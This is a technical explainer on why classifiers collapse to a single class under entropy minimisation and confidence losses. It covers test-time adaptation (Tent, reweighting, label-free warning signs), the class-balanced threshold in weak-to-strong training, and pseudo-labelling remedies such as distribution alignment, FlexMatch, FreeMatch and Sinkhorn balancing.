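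The hospital 4 figures also conflict with another result in the study. A model that classifies 62.8% of those images as normal must miss at least 26% of the tumours, so its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies within each class) can be at most about 87%. But the study reports 92.2% for the same type of network, hospital pair and data split. The 62.8% and 92.2% figures may come from different training runs.

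### Reweighting as a test of the explanation

If the majority's larger influence drives the collapse, equalising the influence of the predicted classes should prevent it. Nielen and colleagues tested this by weighting each example by the inverse frequency of its predicted class:

$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{H_i}{K\,\hat P(\hat y_i)}$$

Here $B$ is the number of examples in the batch, $H_i$ the entropy of the prediction on example $i$, $K$ the number of classes and $\hat P(\hat y_i)$ the estimated share of examples in the predicted class. With two classes at 85% and 15%, each majority example has a weight of 0.59 and each minority example 3.33, so each class contributes half of the total weight. The weights do not use the true labels. The estimate is a running average of the predicted shares over recent batches, starting from equal shares.

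They compared this method with Tent on four kinds of medical image, using two networks. The results are balanced accuracies, so a model that always predicts the same class scores 50% with two classes and 33% on the brain scans, which have three.

| Network and method | Tumours, four organs | Mammograms | Breast tissue, five hospitals | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, no adaptation | 86.6% | 59.4% | 87.4% | 42.9% |
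| ResNet, Tent | 88.5% | 58.8% | 87.9% | 44.3% |
| ResNet, reweighted | 89.9% | 62.7% | 96.5% | 44.0% |
| Transformer, no adaptation | 87.1% | 54.4% | 87.0% | 37.2% |
| Transformer, Tent | 87.4% | 54.4% | 87.4% | 37.4% |
| Transformer, reweighted | 88.8% | 55.2% | 95.6% | 36.5% |

Reweighting gained an average of 4.2 points over the unadapted ResNet and 2.6 over the unadapted transformer. Nearly all of the transformer's gain came from the breast tissue images, and its score on the brain scans fell slightly. The original models were weak on the brain scans and mammograms, so adaptation had little correct structure to sharpen.

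On the breast tissue data, Tent's average accuracy was slightly above that of the unadapted model, but Tent still collapsed on some pairs of hospitals. Nielen and colleagues report that it fell to about 50% on "a substantial fraction" of the pairs with both networks, while reweighting never did. The averages limit how large that fraction can be. There are 20 ordered pairs, and the ResNet averaged 87.9% with Tent, so at most four pairs could have been at 50%, even if all the others had scored 100%. The same calculation for the transformer gives a limit of five, so Tent collapsed on at most about a quarter of the pairs.

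That rate is for one method on one family of images, and it doesn't apply to weak-to-strong training or to language-model classifiers in general. Weak labels should make collapse rarer than it is under a pure entropy loss, but a high confidence weight can override them, and we can't tell from the image results which effect is larger.

Reweighting changes only how much each predicted class counts, so its success is good evidence that the classes' unequal influence drives these collapses. It is weaker evidence that the skew comes from merging clusters, because reweighting would also help if the clusters had stayed well separated and only moved relative to the boundary.

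The method works less well when the classes arrive unevenly. Nielen and colleagues also ran ImageNet-C at severity 5, ordering the images so that one class dominated each batch. The table gives accuracy. The decay sets how long earlier batches affect the running average.

| Method | ResNet, usual order | ResNet, one class at a time | Transformer, usual order | Transformer, one class at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
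| No adaptation | 31.4% | 31.4% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Tent | 32.2% | 30.3% | 51.9% | 53.0% |
| Reweighted, decay 0.9 | 48.8% | 38.2% | 64.4% | 42.2% |
| Reweighted, decay 0.99 | 49.7% | 46.8% | 64.9% | 56.2% |

With the shorter memory, the reweighted transformer did much worse than plain Tent on the uneven stream. Suppose 63 of the 64 images in a batch show dogs, and the model labels those correctly but calls the last one a cat. Without any memory of earlier batches, that one image would influence the update as much as the other 63 together. A longer memory reduces this effect because it covers earlier batches in which other classes were common. But if the data remain uneven throughout, even the longer memory can't separate a bias in the model's predictions from a real imbalance in the data.

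### Signs that need no true labels

The predicted class shares are the easiest warning sign to check, because anyone can compute them before training with the confidence objective. At hospital 5 they would have looked suspicious immediately to anyone who expected about half of the images to be normal. In a hospital where 85% of the images really were normal, the same predicted shares would have been correct. A share of 25.5% for geysers is easier to judge, because few photo collections with 1,000 classes contain that many geysers.

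In weak-to-strong training, the student's class proportions can be compared with those of the supervisor's labels, a reference that test-time adaptation lacks. If the supervisor assigns 52% of the examples to class 1 and the student assigns 80%, the student has acquired a skew of its own. This comparison is most useful before the confidence weight reaches 0.5, while the weak labels can still reverse the student's answers directly. Similar proportions don't rule out a skew, because a student can copy its supervisor's.

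A class whose share of predictions starts high and keeps rising is a clearer signal of collapse than a high share alone, although the uneven stream shows that real changes in the data can also produce a rise. Nielen and colleagues tracked the shares through a run under heavy fog. Tent's predictions concentrated on one class within a few hundred batches, while under reweighting the same initial skew faded over the first half of the run.

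Niu and colleagues looked for earlier signs inside the network. One of their measures, which they call inequity, takes the average of the internal representations in a batch and asks how the classifier would label it:

$$I = \log C - H(p')$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $p'$ is the prediction for that average point. If the classifier treats the classes equally, it should be undecided about the average, and the inequity is zero. With two classes and a prediction of 0.99, it is 0.637, close to the maximum of 0.693. Inequity was higher from the start in the run that collapsed than in the healthy run, and it grew faster during the early steps. A second measure, the correlation between different dimensions of the representation, stayed level at first and then jumped at the collapse. This evidence comes mainly from comparing a few runs, so it doesn't provide a cut-off for other models.

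They also found that the gradient grew before the collapse and then dropped to almost zero, and they blamed noisy examples with large gradients. Nielen and colleagues dispute this. They ranked examples by the size of their gradients in the original model, then adapted the model separately on examples from different parts of the ranking. Performance was nearly the same throughout, both where adaptation worked and where it failed, so they concluded that large gradients are an effect of the collapse. Their test doesn't rule out damage from examples whose gradients become large later in the run. In either case, a rising gradient can serve as a warning.

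Very low entropy is a later sign of collapse. Niu and colleagues kept a running average of the entropy and restored the original parameters whenever it fell below a small threshold. The rule is useful as a last resort, but the training objective is itself meant to lower entropy, so the threshold has to be low enough that healthy, confident models aren't reset. In their experiments, the rule triggered only three times with the earlier version of their method and never with the later one.

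Press and colleagues used changes in the predicted labels to estimate accuracy without labels. They recorded the model's predictions on 1,000 images, adapted it for 1,000 steps and counted the images whose predicted class had changed, giving more weight to those that the model had initially been more confident about. Their reasoning was that entropy minimisation tightens clusters, so it should change few labels if the images were well clustered to begin with. A curve fitted on ImageNet data with known labels turns the weighted count $x$ into an estimate of accuracy:

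$$0.00036x^2 - 0.32x + 75.66$$

A count of zero gives an estimate of 75.7%, and a count of 100 gives 47.3%. Across 23 datasets, the estimates were off by an average of 5.75 percentage points. A low estimate means the original model fits the new data poorly. That is a reason for caution about adapting at all, but it doesn't show that the adapted model has collapsed.

### An alarm and a held-out set

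A formal alarm is possible if some old labelled data are available. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, 2025) use 1,000 labelled examples from the original data and no labels from the new stream. They measure uncertainty as one minus the highest class probability. After each update, they choose the uncertainty threshold that best separates the adapted model's right and wrong answers on the labelled examples, then count how many new examples exceed it.

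From that count they subtract the share of labelled examples that the original model classified correctly but still flagged. The remainder, scaled by a constant, is a lower bound on the average error so far. If 60% of the new examples exceed the threshold and the correction is 10%, the error is at least roughly 50%. The alarm sounds when the bound, after an allowance for sampling error, exceeds the original model's error plus a chosen tolerance. With their settings, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 20%, as long as the uncertainty scores still predict errors well enough. Checking that condition requires labels from the new stream.

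One test of the alarm ran Tent on mildly noisy images with a learning rate of 0.1, high enough to make the model assign every image to one class within a few steps. The alarm sounded shortly afterwards, and it stayed silent in a matching run with a suitable learning rate. Uncertainty can reveal a collapsed model, even though that model is certain of everything, probably because the uncertainty threshold is recalibrated on labelled examples. A model that has collapsed on those examples gets almost all of them wrong, so the best threshold drops until nearly everything counts as uncertain. If so, the alarm could miss a model that still works on the old data and has collapsed only on the new.

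The alarm is also slow to detect a late collapse, because it tracks the average error since the start. If the alarm's tolerance is 5 points and a model has an error of 20% for 1,000 batches, then gets everything wrong, the average takes another 67 batches to cross 25%. After 10,000 batches at 20%, it takes 667. The allowance for sampling error makes both delays longer.

Ordinary accuracy measured during the run has the same problem. A model that is right on 90% of the first 9,000 images and 50% of the next 1,000 still averages 86%, although it has become useless by the end. Nielen and colleagues therefore set aside 20% of the images from each new medical source and scored the final model on those. This requires labels for the set-aside images. The final model's predicted class shares can be computed without labels and reveal a constant answer just as clearly.

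### Why a good ranking can hide a collapse

ROC AUC depends only on how the model's outputs are ranked, so it can stay perfect while a shared shift moves every output to the same side of the threshold and balanced accuracy falls to 50%.

Nielen and colleagues report such a gap before any adaptation. On the breast tissue data, the ResNet had an average AUC of 97.0% but a balanced accuracy of 87.4%, so it ranked most images correctly while putting many on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

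With Tent, AUC fell to 93.9% while average balanced accuracy rose slightly to 87.9% on the same data. AUC fell because entropy minimisation also makes the model more confident in its mistakes, which worsens the ranking that AUC measures. Average accuracy did not show this damage, so AUC is worth reporting alongside accuracy and predicted class shares. But AUC alone cannot rule out a collapse, so EleutherAI's results leave open whether any of its students had settled on one class.

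## How does the class-balanced threshold in weak-to-strong training work, and what did it change?

Burns and colleagues hardened the student's predictions into labels using the ranking of the examples, which stays the same when all the outputs shift together. They reset the threshold for every batch so that exactly half of the examples lay above it. This class-balanced threshold splits the student's own labels evenly, however lopsided its outputs are.

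### The procedure

For a batch of 32 examples, which is the size they used on the language tasks, one training step goes as follows.

1. The student gives each example a probability of belonging to class 1.
2. The training code ranks the 32 probabilities and places the threshold $t$ between the 16th and 17th highest.
3. The 16 examples above $t$ get the hardened label 1 and the other 16 get 0.
4. Each example's target is $(1-\alpha)$ times the weak label plus $\alpha$ times the hardened label.
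5. The code computes the cross-entropy between the predictions and the targets and adjusts the student's parameters to lower it. It treats the targets as constants, and computes new ones for the next batch.

The students trained for two passes through the data, so $\alpha$ finished warming up two fifths of the way through the first pass, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

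The class-balanced threshold is used only during training. At test time, the student predicts the class with the higher probability, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. A student whose outputs are all above 0.5 therefore predicts the same class for every example, even if it ranks the examples perfectly. The balanced labels help only if training on them moves some of those outputs back below 0.5.

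### One batch of eight

Suppose a student has drifted towards class 1 and gives all eight examples in a small batch a probability above 0.5. Its ranking is still perfect: examples A to D belong to class 1 and E to H to class 0. The supervisor is wrong about C and F. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the two thresholds produce these targets:

| Example | Student | Weak label | Hardened at 0.5 | Target | Hardened, balanced | Target |
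|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| E | 0.78 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.15 |
| F | 0.70 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.30 |
| G | 0.62 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 |
| H | 0.55 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.05 |

With the fixed threshold, every target is above 0.5. Even example H, which the supervisor puts at 0.1, has a target of 0.55. A student that matched these targets exactly would assign every example to class 1, so it would get the same hardened labels next time.

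The balanced threshold falls between 0.86 and 0.78, and the last four targets drop far below 0.5. The student also keeps both of its corrections, placing C in class 1 and F in class 0 although the supervisor leans the other way on each.

The push on each logit is the target minus the prediction, so the average push on the batch is the average target minus the average prediction. The student's average prediction is 0.79. The average target is 0.75 with the fixed threshold and 0.50 with the balanced one, so the average pushes are −0.04 and −0.29. Both move the student away from class 1, but the balanced push is about seven times as strong and continues as long as the examples are all on one side.

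The name "confidence loss" is misleading here. Example E starts at 0.78 and has to pass through 0.5 to reach its target, so the student becomes less certain about E before it becomes more certain. The balanced term rewards confidence in how the student ranks the examples, which matches confidence in its answers only when about half of the answers already fall in each class.

### Why a shared shift cannot change the labels

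Suppose an update adds the same number $b$ to each of the student's logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$, so that the probabilities become $\sigma(z_i + b)$. Since $\sigma$ is increasing, the examples keep their ranking, and the same ones make up the top half. The hardened labels are therefore the same for every value of $b$.

This breaks the feedback loop that produces collapse. With fixed labels, the derivative of the average loss with respect to $b$ is

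$$L'(b) = \frac1n\sum_i \sigma(z_i+b) - \Big[(1-\alpha)\,\bar w + \frac{\alpha}{2}\Big]$$

where $\bar w$ is the average weak label in the batch. The first term rises steadily from 0 to 1 as $b$ increases, while the bracket stays constant, so the loss has a single minimum. With a threshold of 0.5, the $\frac12$ in the bracket would be the share of examples currently above 0.5, and that share moves in the same direction as $b$.

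In the segmentation example with 60 background and 40 foreground pixels, hardened labels with a fixed threshold and no weak labels moved $b$ down, against the minority class, until it settled at about −0.33. If the threshold instead splits the pixels evenly, breaking ties at random, $b$ moves up and settles at about 0.10.

Balancing also limits which mistakes can sustain themselves. For a fixed batch of eight examples, with $\alpha$ at 0.5 or more and a threshold of 0.5, all 256 ways of assigning the examples to two classes can sustain themselves, including the two that put every example in the same class. With the balanced threshold, only the 70 assignments with four examples in each class can.

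Most of the 70 balanced splits are still wrong. A student that ranks the examples in reverse order, or by an irrelevant feature such as length, also ends up with four in each class, and the confidence term reinforces that split as strongly as the correct one. Only the weak labels push the student toward the correct split, so balancing doesn't replace the warm-up, which gives the student time to learn a useful ranking from those labels.

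Real updates also move some logits more than others. If most of each weak-to-strong update shifts all logits by the same amount, as in the entropy steps on the segmentation prompts, any one step should mostly preserve the ranking. But the uneven part of the shift can build up over many steps, and the balanced threshold doesn't correct a ranking that slowly gets worse.

If a student gives every example exactly the same output, no threshold can put half of the examples above it. If the outputs differ only slightly, say from 0.990 to 0.999, the procedure still labels the lower half 0. This counteracts the collapse if the small differences track the true classes, as they do when the student's AUC is high. Otherwise it trains the student on noise.

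### What the authors report

Burns and colleagues wrote that balancing had "a small or neutral effect" for most pairs of supervisor and student and most datasets, but made a significant improvement in a few settings. They do not name those settings or give accuracies with and without balancing, so the paper doesn't show how large the gains were or whether they came from preventing collapse. The large gain in the median performance gap recovered is the result of using the confidence term, the warm-up and the balanced threshold together.

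The negative results without balancing in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" sound more serious than the small or neutral effect the paper also describes. Both descriptions could be accurate if the failures occurred in only a few settings. The failures may also concern the entropy loss and the other alternative tested, since that passage mainly discusses those. A direct comparison on the 22 tasks, with the threshold fixed at 0.5 in one set of runs, would show how much balancing matters.

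The class-balanced threshold probably had little to correct, because the training data was already nearly balanced. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" turned multiple-choice questions into separate true-or-false items, aiming to keep as many correct answers as wrong ones for each question. If one class still made up more than 55% of a dataset, random examples were dropped from it until the classes were equal. The supervisor therefore learned from nearly balanced data, and its labels should have been roughly balanced too. After a warm-up on those labels, few students would have been heavily skewed toward one class.

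Early stopping may also have hidden some collapses. On the language tasks, the decision to stop training was based on how often the student agreed with the weak labels on held-out examples. A student that collapsed to one class partway through training would agree with a supervisor whose labels were evenly split between two classes on only about half of those examples, so early stopping would tend to keep a version from before the collapse. The unbalanced run would then score only slightly worse than the balanced one, or just as well, even though it had collapsed.

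Burns and colleagues tuned the method's settings only on smaller models and 8 of the datasets, and set aside the full GPT-4 model and most of the other datasets. This makes it less likely that the overall gain comes from tuning, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the threshold.

The confidence losses also gave negative results on highly imbalanced training data. A plausible cause is that forcing half of a batch into each class mislabels part of the larger class. For imbalanced data, a footnote in the paper recommends computing each class's share from the weak model's predictions.

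Burns and colleagues consider the approach practical only for classification with few classes. With 1,000 classes, a batch of 32 can't contain more than 32 of them, so no split of the batch could match the overall proportions. On their chess puzzles, the model writes out a move instead of choosing between fixed classes, so there are no classes to balance. They also tried a related loss that doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, with a target proportional to the product of the supervisor's and the student's probabilities. In early experiments, it beat plain training on two language tasks but did much worse than the main confidence loss.

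### Errors from balancing a small batch

A batch is rarely split exactly in half between the two classes, even when they are equally common in the data. If 20 of the 32 examples belong to class 1 and the student ranks them all above the class 0 examples, the balanced threshold still labels only the top 16 as class 1 and mislabels the other four class 1 examples as class 0.

Let $K$ be the number of examples of class 1 in a batch of $n$, where $n$ is even. With a perfect ranking, the number of wrong labels is $|K - n/2|$. If each example is equally likely to belong to either class, $K$ follows a binomial distribution, and the expected share of wrong labels is

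$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\,\Big|K-\frac n2\Big| = \frac12\binom{n}{n/2}\,2^{-n}$$

The average fraction of hardened labels that are wrong is half the probability that the batch splits exactly evenly between the two classes. For $n = 32$ that probability is 14.0%, so an average of 7.0% of the hardened labels are wrong, or about 2.2 examples per batch.

| Batch size | Chance of an exactly even split | Average share of wrong labels |
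|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27.3% | 13.7% |
| 32 | 14.0% | 7.0% |
| 128 | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| 512 | 3.5% | 1.8% |

Quadrupling the batch size roughly halves the error. With a batch of 32, the error would be about 8% for a dataset at the 55% limit that Burns and colleagues allowed.

The errors fall on the examples nearest the middle of the ranking. An example that ranks higher than 55% of the whole dataset has a correct label of 1, and in a batch with 31 random others it lands in the top half about 71% of the time. This rises to about 87% at the 60th percentile, and at the 75th the example almost never gets the wrong label. Over many batches, the hardened labels average out to something like a soft label, close to 0.5 in the middle and close to 0 or 1 at the ends. But each student saw an example only twice, so any averaging has to come from similar examples.

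A fixed threshold of 0.5 makes none of these errors if the student ranks the examples perfectly and 0.5 separates its outputs for the two classes. On this calculation, balancing a batch of 32 reduces errors only when drift would otherwise put more than about 7% of the examples on the wrong side of the threshold. The gain can then be large, since a full collapse mislabels half of the batch. Most students trained on balanced data presumably never drifted that far, which would explain why the reported effect was usually small and only occasionally significant.

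A wrong hardened label shifts the training target further when the confidence weight $\alpha$ is higher. Suppose the supervisor gives a class 1 example a probability of 0.7 for class 1, and the balanced threshold wrongly labels it 0. The target is 0.56 when $\alpha = 0.2$, which still favors class 1, but it falls to 0.35 when $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.175 when $\alpha = 0.75$. Wrong labels caused by sampling error in the threshold are one likely source of the small-batch instability that led *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* to use $\alpha = 0.2$. At that weight, however, the student's hardened label can change which class the target favors only when the weak label is between 0.375 and 0.625.

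### The released code follows the supervisor

Burns and colleagues released code for weak-to-strong experiments in OpenAI's official repository. The loss file averages the supervisor's soft labels over the batch and sets the threshold so that about the same share of the student's predictions falls in class 1, rather than always half. If the weak labels in a batch average 0.3, roughly 30% of the examples get the hardened label 1.

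This can reduce the sampling error, because the supervisor's average moves with the true share of class 1 in the batch. In the batch with 20 examples of class 1, suppose the supervisor gives 0.9 to each of those and 0.1 to the other 12. The average weak label is 0.6, and the code labels 19 examples as class 1, so a student with a perfect ranking gets one wrong label instead of four. A less confident supervisor helps less. If it gives 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.525, the code labels 17 examples as class 1, and three labels are wrong.

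The drawback is that the student's hardened labels now reflect the supervisor's skew. If the weak labels average 0.8 on balanced data, about 80% of the student's hardened labels will be 1. A shared shift in the student's logits still doesn't change these labels, because they depend on the student only through how it ranks the examples. The threshold therefore still protects against collapse unless the supervisor itself heavily favors one class.

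The warm-up also differs between the paper and the code. The paper describes a steady rise to the full weight over the first 20% of training. In the code, the weight during the first 10% is 0.5 times the fraction of training completed, so it rises only to 0.05 and then jumps to 0.5. A steady rise would require dividing that fraction by 0.1, which the code doesn't do, perhaps by oversight. The weak labels therefore go almost at once from supplying at least 95% of the target to being unable to override a hardened label.

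The code also initializes the student's output layer differently, setting all weights to zero instead of copying the weights for the tokens "0" and "1". Every example therefore has a probability of exactly 0.5 before the first update, and the code gives all these tied predictions the hardened label 0. This does no harm because the confidence weight is zero at that step, but a constant nonzero confidence weight from the start would train the student on the same label for every example.

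Burns and colleagues describe the code as "not well tested" and say that its settings differ from those in the paper. They still got qualitatively similar results with large gaps in model size and several random seeds. Anyone who uses the repository is therefore testing a variant of the published threshold, and should say which version they ran.

### Replications

EleutherAI's code processed one example at a time and updated the model after every 32, so it couldn't rank a whole batch at once. Instead, it used the median of the most recent 32 predictions as the threshold. If the student changes slowly and the window includes the current prediction, each example is again compared with 31 others, so the average labelling error from sampling is the same 7.0%.

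The shift argument holds only approximately for this version. Just after an update, most predictions in the window come from the student before that update. If the update raised every logit, the threshold would be slightly too low for the next few examples, and too many of them would get label 1. The error disappears once the window has filled with new predictions, and it should be small if each update is small.

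EleutherAI trained on 25 datasets and excluded four on which all its models were nearly perfect. The confidence loss, run with $\alpha = 0.5$, did better on 16 of the other 21. A one-sided paired t-test of its average gain gave a p-value of 0.135, and a one-sided Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave 0.079.

If the two loss functions were equally good and the datasets were independent, 16 or more wins out of 21 would happen by chance about 1.3% of the time. The datasets aren't fully independent, since they include two versions of the same science questions. Tests that take the size of the differences into account gave weaker results, which suggests that the drops on some of the other five datasets were large compared with the typical gain.

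These results don't isolate the effect of the balanced threshold, because EleutherAI did not run the same loss with the threshold fixed at 0.5. The threshold mainly corrects a shift shared by all examples, and ROC AUC doesn't change when such a shift is corrected, so these scores could have missed even a large benefit. The group also tested the entropy version of the loss, which has no threshold, and found it no more convincing than plain cross-entropy.

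*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later measured accuracy, which a shared shift does affect. It compared the confidence loss with cross-entropy for six supervisor-student pairs on each of two datasets of human or AI preferences between responses, one about harmlessness and one mainly about helpfulness.

| Dataset | Pairs where the confidence loss did better | Average change in accuracy | Largest gain | Largest loss |
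|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 1 of 6 | −0.08 points | +0.63 | −0.38 |
| Helpfulness | 6 of 6 | +0.60 points | +1.70 | none |

The largest gain came when a model with 1.8 billion parameters supervised one with 14 billion. Xu and colleagues add that the warm-up of the confidence loss needs careful tuning. None of the students seems to have collapsed, since accuracy was at least 92.8% on the harmlessness data and 66.2% on the helpfulness data.

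It is unclear whether Xu and colleagues' version balanced the classes. In a footnote, they describe the threshold of Burns and colleagues as determining whether to harden a prediction, which implies that uncertain predictions stay soft. In the original loss, every prediction becomes 0 or 1, and the threshold determines which. If Xu and colleagues hardened each prediction to its more likely class, their students avoided collapse without any balancing, which would support the view that the weak labels and the warm-up are often enough.

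## How do pseudo-labelling methods keep their labels spread over the classes?

The class-balanced threshold handles two classes of known size. Image classifiers often have ten, a hundred or a thousand classes, and their developers met the same problem years before weak-to-strong training. Most of those developers worked on semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on a small labelled set and on pseudo-labels for a much larger unlabelled one. Some of their remedies change the pseudo-labels, while others change the loss or which examples count towards it.

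### Distribution alignment

Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *ReMixMatch*, trained image classifiers with as few as four labelled pictures per class. For each unlabelled picture, the model makes a prediction from a lightly altered copy, and that prediction becomes the label for several heavily distorted copies. Distribution alignment corrects the prediction before it becomes a label. Let $q_k$ be the predicted probability of class $k$, $\pi_k$ the target share of that class, and $m_k$ the model's average prediction for it over the last 128 batches. The corrected label is

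$$\tilde q_k = \frac{q_k\,\pi_k/m_k}{\sum_j q_j\,\pi_j/m_j}$$

The ratio $\pi_k/m_k$ is below 1 for a class the model has been predicting too often and above 1 for a class it has predicted too rarely. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

Suppose two classes are equally common, but the model's average prediction for class 1 has risen to 0.8. If the model predicts class 1 with probability 0.7 for an example, class 1 gets 0.7 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.4375 and class 0 gets 0.3 × 0.5/0.2 = 0.75. Renormalising gives class 1 a probability of 0.37, so the label now favours class 0. ReMixMatch then sharpens the label by squaring the probabilities and renormalising, which lowers class 1 to 0.25.

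With two classes, the correction amounts to moving the threshold. Writing $m$ and $\pi$ for the values of class 1, the label switches sides at the prediction $t$ for which

$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{m}{1-m}\Big/\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If the target is one half, the threshold $t$ equals $m$, the model's running average prediction. In the batch of eight examples where every output was above 0.5, the average was 0.79. This falls between the fourth and fifth highest outputs, so a running average of 0.79 would split the batch the same way as its median.

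The two thresholds differ when the model is confident and the classes are uneven. Suppose 70 of 100 examples belong to class 1, and the model correctly gives them 0.95 and the other examples 0.05. Splitting at the median puts 50 examples in each class, which mislabels 20 examples of class 1. The average is 0.68, so with distribution alignment every example keeps its class, even though the method wrongly assumes that half the examples belong to class 1. It can tolerate this error because it only moves the labels towards the assumed share, and the corrected labels still average 0.64 for class 1.

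If a model gives every input the same prediction, $q$ equals $m$ and the corrected label is $\pi$. A model that has collapsed to 0.99 then gets the label 0.5 for every example, which pushes its predictions back towards 0.5 instead of reinforcing its confidence. But the correction takes time to work. If the predictions jumped from an average of 0.5 to a constant 0.99, the running average would be only about 0.75 after 64 batches, and the corrected label would still be 0.97.

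Berthelot and colleagues took the target shares from their labelled examples, so the method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled data have the same class proportions. They tested each part of their method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs from ten equally common classes, with 250 labels. The error was 5.94% for the full method and 7.28% without distribution alignment. That comparison used a single choice of the 250 labels, so the size of the gain is uncertain. They also found that the gap between the model's average predictions and the true class shares was much smaller throughout training with alignment than without it.

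Berthelot and colleagues report that with only 40 labels, distribution alignment alone did not prevent collapse. They also had to train the model on a side task, predicting how far a picture had been rotated.

### Thresholds that differ by class

Many semi-supervised methods use a pseudo-label only if the model is confident enough. FixMatch, a 2020 method that later work often uses as a baseline, requires a probability above 0.95. Such a threshold determines whether an example is used, while the hardening threshold in the mixed loss determines its class.

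A single confidence threshold can skew the labels even when the data are balanced and the decision boundary lies in the middle. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed this in *FreeMatch* for two equally common classes whose examples form bell curves of different widths. Suppose the curves are centred on −1 and 1, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, and the model's probability for the second class at position $x$ is $\sigma(2x)$. By their formula, a threshold of 0.95 pseudo-labels 15.9% of all examples as the wide class and 9.0% as the narrow class. A threshold of 0.99 pseudo-labels 4.9% as the wide class and 0.3% as the narrow class. The wide class has more examples far from the boundary, so it supplies most of the very confident predictions.

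Class-balanced self-training, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image segmentation, gives each class its own threshold. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Deep Neural-Network* (2023) describes its central parameters, which set the proportion of pseudo-labels to keep. In its simplest form, the threshold $\tau_c$ for class $c$ satisfies

$$\frac{\text{examples predicted as } c \text{ with confidence above } \tau_c}{\text{examples predicted as } c} = r$$

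with the same share $r$ for every class. If a model assigns 85 of 100 pixels to class A and 15 to class B, a share of 20% keeps 17 labels for A and three for B. A common threshold might keep 40 for A and none for B. Class B therefore stays in training, but the kept labels still follow the model's own proportions of 85 to 15. If those proportions are already wrong, the method reproduces the error.

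Results for this method vary with the task. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, Wang and colleagues measured an error of 16.65%, against 7.47% for FixMatch's fixed threshold. They suggest the error may be higher because the method uses a fixed share of the examples, and that share should change during training. For satellite images, which are closer to the method's original purpose, *Segmenting across places* (2022) chose it as one of the two methods that had done best on an established benchmark.

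Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, lower the threshold for classes that the model has been slow to learn. They count the unlabelled examples $n_c$ that the model has assigned to class $c$ with a probability above 0.95, and set

$$\tau_c = 0.95\;M\!\left(\frac{n_c}{\max_j n_j}\right), \qquad M(x)=\frac{x}{2-x}$$

If the best-learned class has 900 confident examples and another has 300, the ratio is one third and $M$ is 0.2. The first class keeps its threshold of 0.95. The second gets a threshold of 0.19, so almost every prediction of that class passes.

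The counts show how well the model has learned each class only if the classes are about equally common, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, their thresholds cut the error from FixMatch's 7.47% to 4.97%. The difference was largest early on. After 200,000 training steps, FixMatch had an accuracy of 56.35% and had learned half of the classes poorly, while FlexMatch had reached 94.29%. But on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers in which some digits are much rarer than others, FlexMatch did worse than FixMatch:

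| SVHN | FixMatch error | FlexMatch error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 labels | 3.81% | 8.19% |
| 1,000 labels | 1.96% | 6.72% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that a rare digit never has as many confident examples as a common one, no matter how well the model recognizes it. Its threshold therefore stays low, and wrong pseudo-labels keep entering the training data.

They also observed a form of single-class collapse at the start of training, when a model may assign most unlabelled examples to one class because of its random initialisation. The counts $n_c$ are unreliable at that point. Until enough examples have passed 0.95, the method divides each $n_c$ by the number of examples that have not yet passed, which keeps every threshold near zero and lets almost all the data in. This raised accuracy by about 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and about 1 point on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. However,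 letting in more examples doesn't change their pseudo-labels, so the labelled examples still have to correct the early skew.

FreeMatch removes the fixed 0.95. Its overall threshold $\bar\tau$ is a running average of the model's confidence on unlabelled data, so it rises as the model learns, and each class has a threshold in proportion to its average predicted probability $m_c$:

$$\tau_c = \bar\tau\;\frac{m_c}{\max_j m_j}$$

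If the average confidence is 0.9 and the average predictions for two classes are 0.7 and 0.3, FreeMatch's thresholds are 0.90 and 0.39. The second threshold accepts every example that the model assigns to the rarer class, because the winning class in a two-class problem always has a probability of at least 0.5. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, FreeMatch had an error of 4.92%, practically the same as FlexMatch. On SVHN, whose classes are uneven, Wang and colleagues restricted the thresholds to between 0.90 and 0.95 because low thresholds early in training had hindered learning. FlexMatch also had trouble with low thresholds on SVHN.

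The thresholds in FlexMatch and FreeMatch never move an example from one class to another. If the model assigns no examples to a class, lowering that class's threshold has no effect, so the thresholds can slow a drift towards the majority class but cannot reverse a complete collapse. FreeMatch therefore adds a separate loss term that rewards varied predictions.

### Sinkhorn balancing

*Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning* (Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi, 2019) introduces SeLa, a method that uses no labelled examples. SeLa assigns its own labels to a collection of images and trains a network to predict them, so that the network learns features useful for other tasks. If the labels are free to change along with the network, giving every image the same label minimises the cross-entropy. SeLa excludes that solution by requiring each of the $K$ labels to cover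 exactly $N/K$ of the $N$ images.

Finding the best labels under this requirement is an optimal transport problem, which is the problem of moving goods from sources to destinations with fixed capacities at the lowest total cost. Here the images are the sources, the labels are the destinations, and the negative logarithm of a label's predicted probability for an image takes the place of the shipping cost. With two labels, the best solution gives label 1 to the half of the images with the highest predicted probability for it. The class-balanced threshold of Burns and colleagues makes the same split, so it solves SeLa's problem exactly for one batch and two classes.

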